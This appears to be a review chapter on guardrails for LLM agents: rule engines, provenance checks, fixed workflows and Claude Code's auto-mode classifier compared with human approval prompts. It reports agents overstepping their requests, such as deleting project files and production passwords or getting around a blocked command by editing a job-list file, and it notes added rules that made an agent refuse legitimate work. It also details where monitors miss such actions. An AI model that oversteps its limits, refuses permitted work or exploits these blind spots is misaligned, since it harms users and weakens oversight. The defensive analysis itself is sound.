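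The rollback deleted the agent's mistaken conclusion from its context, which is probably part of why these repairs worked and the new plans in Wang and colleagues' traces failed. The tasks were also simpler. Dubey used small models and mostly simulated tools, and many of the failures were addition errors. When a tool itself was broken, a second attempt usually returned the same bad result.

The exact checks worked unchanged on a second model, catching all 110 of its failures without flagging any of its 10 correct runs. But when Dubey calibrated the statistical monitor on one model and used it on another, its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance, and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.89, so companies that rely on such a monitor have to recalibrate it whenever they change the agent's model.

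Dubey's checks look for missing required calls, totals that don't match when recalculated, and malformed results, so they miss a wrong value that looks plausible. All three would pass the grinder refund, because the agent made every call a refund requires, $86 matches the tool's record for order 1182, and the payment system's reply had the usual form.

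## Fixed rules on tool calls: formats, permissions, order and origin of values

A rule engine is a program that checks each tool call an agent proposes against rules people wrote in advance. It does this before the call takes effect, usually within milliseconds, and always returns the same result for the same call and records. The rules can cover the format of a call, the agent's permissions and limits, the order of steps, and the origin of each value in the call.

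### How a rule engine handles a call

When the model writes a tool call, the harness holds it and hands it to the rule engine. The engine gathers the facts its rules refer to: the call's arguments, the current records and the log of earlier steps. It then passes the call to the tool, blocks it, or returns it to the agent with a reason so the agent can correct it.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe an engine with three kinds of rule. A permit allows a type of call, a requirement adds a condition, and a prohibition rules a call out. The engine lets a call through only if

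(at least one permit applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no rule produced an error)

Because of the last condition, the engine blocks a call when a record it needs is missing. Sankar and colleagues wrote the engine in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They proved that its verdicts always match the formal meaning of the rules, but the proof does not cover whether the rules are right.

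The engine must take its facts from sources the agent cannot write to. If a rule requires the customer's confirmation, the engine needs a stored confirmation of that exact call, not just the agent's claim that the customer agreed, and it accepts that confirmation only once. The engine also logs each call before sending it to the tool, which prevents an agent that has received no answer from issuing the same refund again. These checks cover only calls that pass through the engine, so they do little good if the agent also has a password for direct access to the payment system.

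### Four rules that allow the wrong refund

Suppose the shop writes four rules for refunds, with a $200 limit. The customer with the cracked kettle has verified their identity, and the agent proposes to refund the grinder.

| Rule | Correct call: order 1179, $64 | Actual call: order 1182, $86 |
|---|---|---|
| The order exists and belongs to this customer | Passes | Passes |
| The refund is no more than the price paid | Passes ($64 of $64) | Passes ($86 of $86) |
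| The customer verified their identity earlier in the conversation | Passes | Passes |
| The refund is no more than $200 | Passes | Passes |

These rules would stop an unauthorised refund, but they can't distinguish the two calls in the table because no rule uses the customer's message. Lowering the limit to $70 would block the mistaken call, but it would also block every justified refund of a grinder.

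Real refund tools may check even less. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a test of LLM judges, includes a simulated refund tool that checks only that the order exists and has not been refunded, and that the amount is positive and no more than the order total. The tool would therefore refund a purchase that is too old to return.

### Why following the rules does not raise success much

Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules based on the policies in tau2-bench and tested them with five Qwen models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Without the engine, the agents made at least 33 record changes that the rules forbade, and with it they made none. The share of successful tasks did not rise. It was 72.7% without the engine, 68.9% when the engine only told the agent that it had blocked a call, and 70.9% when it also explained which rule the call had broken.

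The forbidden changes occurred in only 28 of 1,390 conversations, whereas about 380 conversations failed. Preventing every forbidden change could therefore have raised the success rate by about two percentage points at most. Even when the engine explained why it had blocked an action, agents met the missing condition and completed the action in only 9.1% of cases.

The same pattern appears with stronger models. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated customer-management tasks. Of these tasks, 165 explicitly prohibited certain actions, such as calling a particular tool or changing a particular record. Agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of the 2,640 runs of these tasks but fully succeeded in only 66.8%. Of the 876 failed runs, 644 (73.5%) broke no prohibition, so perfect enforcement could have prevented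 at most about a quarter of the failures.

In one failed run, the agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed the benchmark's checks, and only the state check showed that the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. If someone had written a rule allowing each checkout only once, it would have stopped the error.

Enforcement helps more when an agent often breaks the rules. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a 26-billion-parameter model broke the airline policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed records. Fixed rules cut this to 2.6%, and the agent became more likely to succeed several times in a row. In retail, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, but task success did not improve. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), enforcement raised a 235-billion-parameter model's success rate on the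 airline tasks from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the policy.

### Actions that name what they expect to find

A rule can catch more errors if the action contains something to compare with the real records. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studied this in shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) and code edits.

The command test used 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from a public collection. The other 7,944 were invalid, split equally among four faults: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option and an invalid short option. Options are settings such as `--recursive` (long) or `-r` (short). The checker had the shell parse the syntax, looked for the program on the computer, and compared the options with those it had extracted from the program's help text, all without running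 any of the commands.

| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and existence of the program | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, existence and options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but ignoring one ambiguous kind of option | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All 198 false alarms in the middle row came from real options the checker had failed to extract from the help text. The test also contained far more errors than a working agent would make. If 2% of commands were invalid, only about 16% of the commands flagged at the 10.0% false-positive rate would be invalid. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking commands only when they fail the exact checks on syntax and existence, and treating unknown options as warnings.

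Even the exact checks may add little safety, because the shell usually reports such faults itself and the agent can read the error message. A valid command that deletes the wrong folder is more dangerous, and the checker lets it through. The faults were also artificial, and all 42 commands that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid.

The edit test is more useful for designing tools. To change a file, an agent has to tell the editing software where the change belongs. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files, determined the correct result of each in advance, and wrote them in several formats. In some trials, lines had moved or the indentation had changed, as can happen after an agent reads a file but before it edits it.

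| How the edit identifies its target | State of the file | Applied correctly | Applied wrongly with no error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | Shifted by one line | 0% | 99.1% |
| Name of the function | Unchanged | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Exact quotation of the old code | Changed | 17.6% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation of the old code | Changed | 97.7% | 2.3% |

An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 doesn't include the text those lines are supposed to contain. If somebody has added a line at the top of the file, the instruction is still valid, and the software overwrites the wrong text. Identifying code by function name failed when a file contained two functions with the same name.

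When an agent's edit quotes the old code, the software can check that this text appears in exactly one place. If it doesn't, the edit fails with an error message, and the agent can read the file again. However, exact matching rejects many good edits because of small changes in spacing. Approximate matching accepts more of them but is risky for edits with several parts, where it put 39% of changes in the wrong place.

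An order number has the same weakness as a line number, since almost any valid number points to something. The shop could require the agent to include the product name in each refund call. If the agent wrote "kettle" but gave the wrong order number, 1182, the software would find a coffee grinder on that order and send the call back to the agent. If the agent wrongly believed that the customer wanted to return the grinder, it would write "grinder" and the call would pass. As Althoubi acknowledges, these checks establish whether an action can be carried out as written, not whether it is the right action.

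### Required steps and their order

Some calls are wrong only because of when the agent makes them. American Express's *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a transfer with four steps: verify the customer's identity, validate the account, approve the transaction and execute the transfer. An agent that skips to the last step may still write a valid call. A sequence rule checks the call against the log of completed steps and, if a step is missing, blocks the call and reports which one. The paper also recommends limits on how often a step can run. It describes a design and reports no measurements.

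Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such rules in simulated projects. A user gave the agent a list of steps that depended on one another, then requested them out of order, cancelled some and mentioned others already finished. The 235-billion-parameter model, without extended reasoning, had to handle every request correctly.

| What the agent received | Projects handled without error |
|---|---|
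| Only the conversation | 38% |
| The conversation and an accurate checklist | 55% |
| An instruction each turn on whether the step was due | 84% |
| The same instruction, with software blocking steps that were not due | 98% |

In one project, the checklist showed that the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate. When the user mentioned the certificate again, the agent noted that the step was done but repeated it. Letting the model reason before each reply narrowed these gaps, and blocking then had no clear advantage over instructions.

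A rule engine can block an action but can't make the agent take one, which matters because agents often skip steps. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. About a third of the scenarios contained a planted difficulty, such as incomplete data or a hostile instruction. The table shows how Claude Opus 4.5 failed on one of the three agent frameworks.

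| Failure | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required call | Creates a calendar event without checking for conflicts | 45.8% |
| Repeated calls | Keeps making the same unsuitable call | 22.3% |
| Invalid or missing values | Writes a date in the wrong format | 15.4% |
| Wrong tool | Looks for free slots when it should check for conflicts | 15.3% |
| Wrong order | Cancels an order before checking whether it is eligible | 1.2% |

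A sequence rule can catch the missing calendar check when the agent tries to create the event. If no later call depends on the omitted step, the engine has no call to block.

Naik and colleagues then added three guardrails that validated the arguments of each call, checked for skipped tools and flagged irrelevant calls. The guardrails returned faulty calls with feedback, and if two corrections failed, they blocked the call and alerted a person. With the guardrails, 30 (19.9%) of Claude Opus 4.5's 151 failures became successes and 2 (0.5%) of its 429 successes became failures, which raised its success rate from 74% to about 79%. Across the six models, success rates rose by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points.

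These results do not show what fixed rules can achieve, because all three guardrails ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Naik and colleagues describe them as rule-based. They presumably used a model because deciding whether a tool is missing requires understanding the request. The same model also helped generate the scenarios and graded the results. It may have missed some of the same mistakes as guardrail and as grader, in which case the real benefit is smaller than measured.

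### Tracing each value to its source

A provenance check establishes where the values in a call came from, and sometimes a fixed rule can do this. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer returned an item worth $989.70 and the agent proposed to credit a Mastercard. The customer owned the order, the shop had delivered it, and the card was on the customer's profile, so the general rules allowed the refund. But another rule required the money to go to the original payment method or a gift card. The order's payment history showed that the customer had paid with a gift card, so the check returned the call with this explanation. The customer accepted a refund to the gift card, and the agent sent it.

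This rule works because the shop can say in advance which record contains the right value. The right order number depends on what each customer writes. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, use a language model for such cases and distinguish three kinds of error:

- **Tool error:** the user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent calls the tool that sends money.
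- **Parameter error:** the agent chooses the right tool but enters $300 instead of $30.
- **Interpretation error:** the user says to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays it without asking whether the user wanted to pay or decline.

For parameters, the central condition is

for every value v in the call, there is evidence e in the request or in earlier tool results from which v can be derived

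The evidence can support a value without stating it word for word. For example, if a user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, the evidence supports a payment of $1,700. The call must also suit its task. Finally, the checker looks for other actions that the evidence supports equally well. If it finds any, it stops the call so that the agent can ask the user.

She and colleagues compared this procedure with a single question to an LLM judge, using 11 different models as the checker.

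| Runs tested | Single judge | Provenance check |
|---|---|---|
| 148 runs with errors, mostly on vague requests | Missed 44.3% | Missed 2.1% |
| 62 runs with errors, mostly a wrong tool or value | Missed 32.4% | Missed 18.7% |
| 34 correct runs | Stopped 10.9% | Stopped 14.5% |
| 326 runs that completed the task | Stopped 31.2% | Stopped 13.0% |

The procedure is much better at finding vague requests than at finding wrong tools and values, for which She and colleagues give no separate rates. With GPT-5 as the checker, it missed 7.4% of the errors in the second row, while the single judge missed 2.3%. The increase in false alarms on correct runs was not statistically significant, but 34 runs are too few to rule out a real increase. A question to the user may also have been justified in some of the 326 completed runs, so not every stop there was necessarily a false alarm.

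In the grinder refund, the order lookup supplied both 1182 and $86, so both values have a source. The test of whether the call suits the task might still catch the error, but She and colleagues' system takes the task description from the agent's own plan. If the plan is "refund the customer's grinder", the call suits it. The check would be more useful if the customer had written only "Please refund my order", because two orders would fit that request equally well.

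The system also skips values that an agent must compose, such as the text of an email. It averaged 3.6 model calls per case, cost about one cent, and took several seconds on some models.

### Fixed workflows and the claim of "zero hallucination"

A company can also use a fixed workflow, in which ordinary software decides which step comes next and the model does small jobs within those steps, such as reading an amount from an invoice. The shop's software could verify the customer, list the orders and use the model only to identify which product the message is about. The software would then look up the order number and price, apply the return policy and issue the refund.

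This design is well suited to requests that follow a few known patterns. Unlike a rule engine, the workflow can force a required step to happen. The model can't skip the identity check, repeat a payment or mistype an order number, because the workflow handles those tasks. Each of the model's answers is also small enough to check against a source. But somebody has to program a path for each type of request, and any request without one must go to a person.

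*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) accepts that any language model can hallucinate, that is, produce statements its sources do not support. It argues that the surrounding system can stop hallucinations from reaching users unnoticed if it combines fixed workflows with approved documents, checks against the source, refusal when evidence is weak, logging and monitoring. The paper was written for FlowX.AI, which sells such systems.

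The check on extracted values gives 0.30 points if the value appears in the document, 0.40 if it stands next to the expected label, and 0.15 each for a valid format and a plausible size. If an invoice says "Total Due: €1,234.56", that amount scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and returns €1,243.56, the score falls to 0.30 and the system sends the document to a person. But if the model reads the wrong invoice correctly, the value still scores 1.00, as $86 would on the grinder's order.

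Răduță and colleagues' experiment does not support the promise of zero hallucination. They tested a simplified version of the source check on 2,700 answers from older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, about 35% of which contained a hallucination. The check had an AUROC of 0.640. Withholding the half of the answers with the weakest support raised the share of answers without a hallucination from 65.1% to 76.0%, so nearly a quarter of the delivered answers still contained one.

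With a threshold set on separate training data, the check had a recall of 84.2% and a precision of 41.5%. This implies that it flagged about 64% of the sound answers, and that almost one in five of the answers it let through still contained a hallucination. It did better on texts written from structured records, with a recall of 95.2% and a precision of 65.4%. An LLM judge reached an AUROC of about 0.85, and averaging its score with that of the source check made the result slightly worse.

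The experiment did not cover the fixed workflow itself or the complete product, so it doesn't show how often hallucinations get through in practice. Răduță and colleagues acknowledge that some will. They say the rate equals the layers' miss rates multiplied together, but this holds only if the layers miss errors independently, which the researchers did not test.

### Writing the rules

Most companies already have written policies, and a language model can translate them into rules. Yu and colleagues found that many of these rules are unusable. One policy required agents to authenticate the customer before any action. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past that step. Another rule required the customer's approval before the agent could even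 look up a flight's status.

Simple comparisons of the draft rules with the tool descriptions exposed such defects in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules. After all repairs, rejections and mergers, 10 of 79 airline drafts and 5 of 53 retail drafts remained. Yu and colleagues also replayed rules over stored conversations from an agent that had worked without those rules. One rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in successful runs. A company can run this test with only its own logs before it switches a rule on.

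Rules can also come from past failures. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, condensed 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules, such as not weakening a failing test unless the task calls for it. They added the rules to the instructions of an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave it 100 new tasks, each with a planted problem such as a missing file or an unsafe request. The share of runs with improper behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, but the share in which the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work rose from zero to 19.3%. The new tasks came from the same collection as the old failures, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules prevent unfamiliar errors. The agent was also only instructed to follow the rules, with no software to enforce them.

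Even a clear policy can leave a choice to whoever writes the rule. The airline policy in tau2-bench requires the customer's confirmation before a change, which could mean one confirmation for each change or one for a whole batch. Yu and colleagues' unguarded agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes under the first reading and 36.8% under the second. Software can enforce either reading, but a person has to choose one before the agent starts work.

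## Approval by people and by a classifier: Claude Code

Fixed rules can't tell whether a customer meant the kettle or the grinder, so a company that wants to check this before it sends the money has to ask a person or another model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used both. It edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and by default it used to ask the user to approve each action. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier (here a language model) makes most of the decisions to allow or block an action. Anthropic has published figures on both methods, and independent researchers have tested the classifier.

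### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

An approval prompt shows the user a tool call before it runs, and the user allows or denies it. The user knows what they meant by the request, so in principle they can catch errors that no rule describes. But developers can receive dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands, and they stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts.

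Many users also avoided the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the file contains.

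A user who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or under pressure to deliver. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, therefore warns against treating repeated approval as a sign that the user wants the system to decide alone.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the mode as a middle way between constant prompts and no checks. The mode began as a preview for team customers and became the default on individual and team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

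### How the classifier decides

Most actions never reach the classifier.

| Proposed action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files, or an action that a narrow user rule allows | Runs at once |
| Editing a file inside the project folder | Runs at once, because version control normally keeps the earlier text |
| Anything else, such as a shell command or a call to an outside service | Goes to the classifier |

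Auto mode suspends the broad allow rules that many users had written, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier's check. Deny rules still apply. According to Anthropic's documentation, an administrator can set a deny rule that blocks an action before it reaches the classifier, and no user can override that rule.

The classifier starts with a fast filter. The model reads the case and outputs yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the command, it runs. If the filter flags it, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding, so Claude Code uses slow reasoning only on the few suspicious calls. When a command is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code escalates to the user.

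The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic instructs it to treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. One of the company's examples closely resembles the grinder refund. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a computing task on a shared cluster. The agent listed the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had asked to cancel a job, but this one could have belonged to a colleague. Anthropic designed the classifier to block such a command because the agent had guessed the target.

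The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, adding explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. But if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a query result or made it up.

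The same design would have trouble catching the mistaken refund. The classifier would receive the word "kettle" and a call to refund order 1182, but not the lookup result that lists 1182 as a coffee grinder. It could block the call because the customer gave no order number, but that rule would also block the correct refund of order 1179.

### The March results

Anthropic measured wrongful blocks on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user asked.

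| | Ordinary calls blocked | Excessive actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning step cut the wrongful blocks from about 850 to about 40, but let through some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped.

The classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to record it. Employees had denied these actions at the time, or someone had flagged them later, so the sample excludes errors that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

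If one call in 1,000 goes too far, then among 10,000 calls the classifier would stop about 8 of the 10 excessive ones and about 40 harmless ones, a precision of roughly 17%. That many false alarms would soon wear out a person answering approval prompts, but they matter less with an automated guardrail because the agent usually only has to try again.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a loosely related remark as consent. One user had written "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change). The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, a command that can overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of something similar earlier in the session as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

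### Requests that leave their limits unstated

Consent is hard to judge because people rarely spell out the limits of a request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked Claude Code to clean up a folder. The agent deleted the temporary files, but also the project's own files and the only copy of its production passwords. It knew how to delete files but misjudged which ones the user wanted gone.

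In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests of this kind, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Each test system also contained similar jobs, files or services that the agent had to leave alone. Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised changes, partly because the agent often lacked the usual command and got the same effect by editing a file that listed the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without sending them to the classifier, so such edits went unchecked. Among the changes that the classifier did review, it let through 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

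Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which presumably happens less often in everyday coding, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The contrast shows that the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of work tested. In Ji and colleagues' test, the miss rate showed no clear trend as requests were worded more vaguely.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and two competitors, Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), a difference that could be due to chance.

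The classifiers often lacked the information needed to recognize an out-of-scope action. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's own files, but the request did not mention owners, so a careful colleague would have had to ask.

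Yang and colleagues then added one statement of the permitted environment, owner and component to each request and submitted the same recorded actions to the classifiers again.

| Claude Code's classifier | Original request | Request with stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions missed | 67% | 8% |
| Authorised actions blocked | 42% | 2% |

The 67% differs from the earlier 13 of 24 because the classifier gave different verdicts when it judged the same actions again. In three rounds it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the 24.

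Stated limits helped less when a command contained only an identifier, as in "cancel my job". Nine models acting as checkers still missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations when the limits were stated. The miss rate fell to 4% only when they could also read the earlier query results, which showed who owned each job. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive such results.

The agents benefited from the added statements too. When they repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none of the three proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the right state rose from 25% to 94%. Yang and colleagues took the statements from the answer key, so they were always correct and complete. A real user would have to think of the limits first, which is easier for a company whose agents handle the same few kinds of request every day.

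A stronger model did not make up for the missing information. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's stored cases to Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 of the 24. But the model refused to answer every case that reached the reasoning step, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so wrongful blocks rose sharply.

Even with the limits stated, the checker in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk, which is the opposite mistake to the one Anthropic had found. It approved most of them on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. A guardrail of this kind should judge authorisation separately from risk, and a low risk rating should not override that judgement.

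### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August, Anthropic published a direct comparison between its classifier and people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

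Testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts allow a fuller comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, the testers denied only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, or 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

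Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, and people who clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own code, so they had little to lose from a destructive command. The published comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in those sessions, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

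The experiment's main limitation as evidence about plausible mistakes is that its commands were clearly dangerous. A classifier can recognise many such commands from their text alone, but deleting the wrong person's job looks exactly like deleting the right one. Yang and colleagues found that the same product missed about half of the actions of this kind. The experiment is good evidence that people stop reading long series of prompts, but it provides little evidence about whether a person or a classifier is better at catching a subtle error.

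### Rejecting plans and approving commands

Claude Code users now approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one command in 100 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. The experiment is better evidence because every tester saw a command that should have been denied.

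The 39% also does not measure how many bad plans people catch. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or want to add something, and Anthropic has not measured how many flawed plans they accept. Still, such a large difference suggests that people engage with plans in a way they don't with commands.

One likely reason is what the user sees. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. Plans and side-by-side comparisons of file changes are the most informative. A plan is also written in ordinary language and appears before the work begins, and the user can compare it with what they want.

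In the shop, an employee could receive either of these requests:

- `issue_refund(order=1182, amount=86)`
- "The customer says the kettle arrived cracked. Refund $86 for the coffee grinder?"

Both describe the same call, but only the second lets the employee see the mistake without opening another system. The software should take "coffee grinder" from the order record, since an agent that has confused the two orders may also describe the action wrongly. Approving a plan at the start would not catch this mistake, because "Refund the damaged item" is a good plan and the wrong order number enters only when the agent carries it out.

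Developers already do much of their oversight before the agent acts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers set limits in advance and planned with the agent, and they also watched it work and reviewed the result.

### Clear prompts and subtle overreach

Plain-language prompts help, but people still approve many actions that nobody asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, each described in everyday words. Seven went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

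| How the system handled permissions | Average prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person | 10.0 | 54% |
| The person set standing rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% |

People who decided on every action did much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, even though the actions they reviewed looked less alarming. They had only 18 prompts to read, and more than a third of the actions deserved a denial, so they had reason to stay alert. Their performance depended on the action. They approved 35% of requests to read bank transactions but 88% of requests to call the airport and confirm a flight.

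The model in the second group passed all seven excessive actions to the person, and people then approved 46% of them. A guardrail that escalates doubtful cases therefore stops an excessive action only if the person rejects it. Some of these approvals probably reflected real preferences, since a traveller may welcome the call to the airport. A company's employee has less freedom to approve an unrequested action that affects a customer.

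Standing rules did worst because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions those rules sent back to them. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, so its result is less certain than those of the other two groups.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two methods using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. The users had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of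 those in auto mode.

Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real stakes, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on production systems, where any mistake is serious.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. In a hypothetical example, each mode has 10,000 sessions, 6 of which involve serious harm. If the safety system flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all 6 harmful ones in each mode, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. To rule out this explanation, Anthropic would have to publish the number of harmful sessions as a share of all sessions in each mode, ideally after assigning the mode at random.

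### Why reviewers accept convincing mistakes

Fatigue explains why people skip over prompts, but people who look closely also miss errors. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

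Those readers were specialists looking at the original image, so they had the evidence against the suggestion in front of them. An employee who approves an agent's action often has to fetch the evidence first. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to check, so employees probably defer more than those readers did. It also reports that showing the system's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

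Researchers have found the same problem in tests with agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked employees of a large technology company to supervise an agent that browsed the web. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

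In a second study, participants judged finished work, and those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they recognised 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%, although the tasks differed between the two displays and only 12 people took part. In a final study, people using an improved display based on that list found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before.

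A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review worked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily found faults that made the visible checks fail, but when faulty code passed those checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Many had run general checks that could not have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

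### Saving human review for high-stakes actions

This evidence shows that a long series of prompts rarely produces careful review, not that careful review is useless. Anthropic makes the same distinction. In March, it called auto mode an improvement for users who had switched off all checks but arguably a step back for those who read every command, and warned that auto mode did not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August, after the experiment had strongly favoured the classifier, it still recommended that users review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

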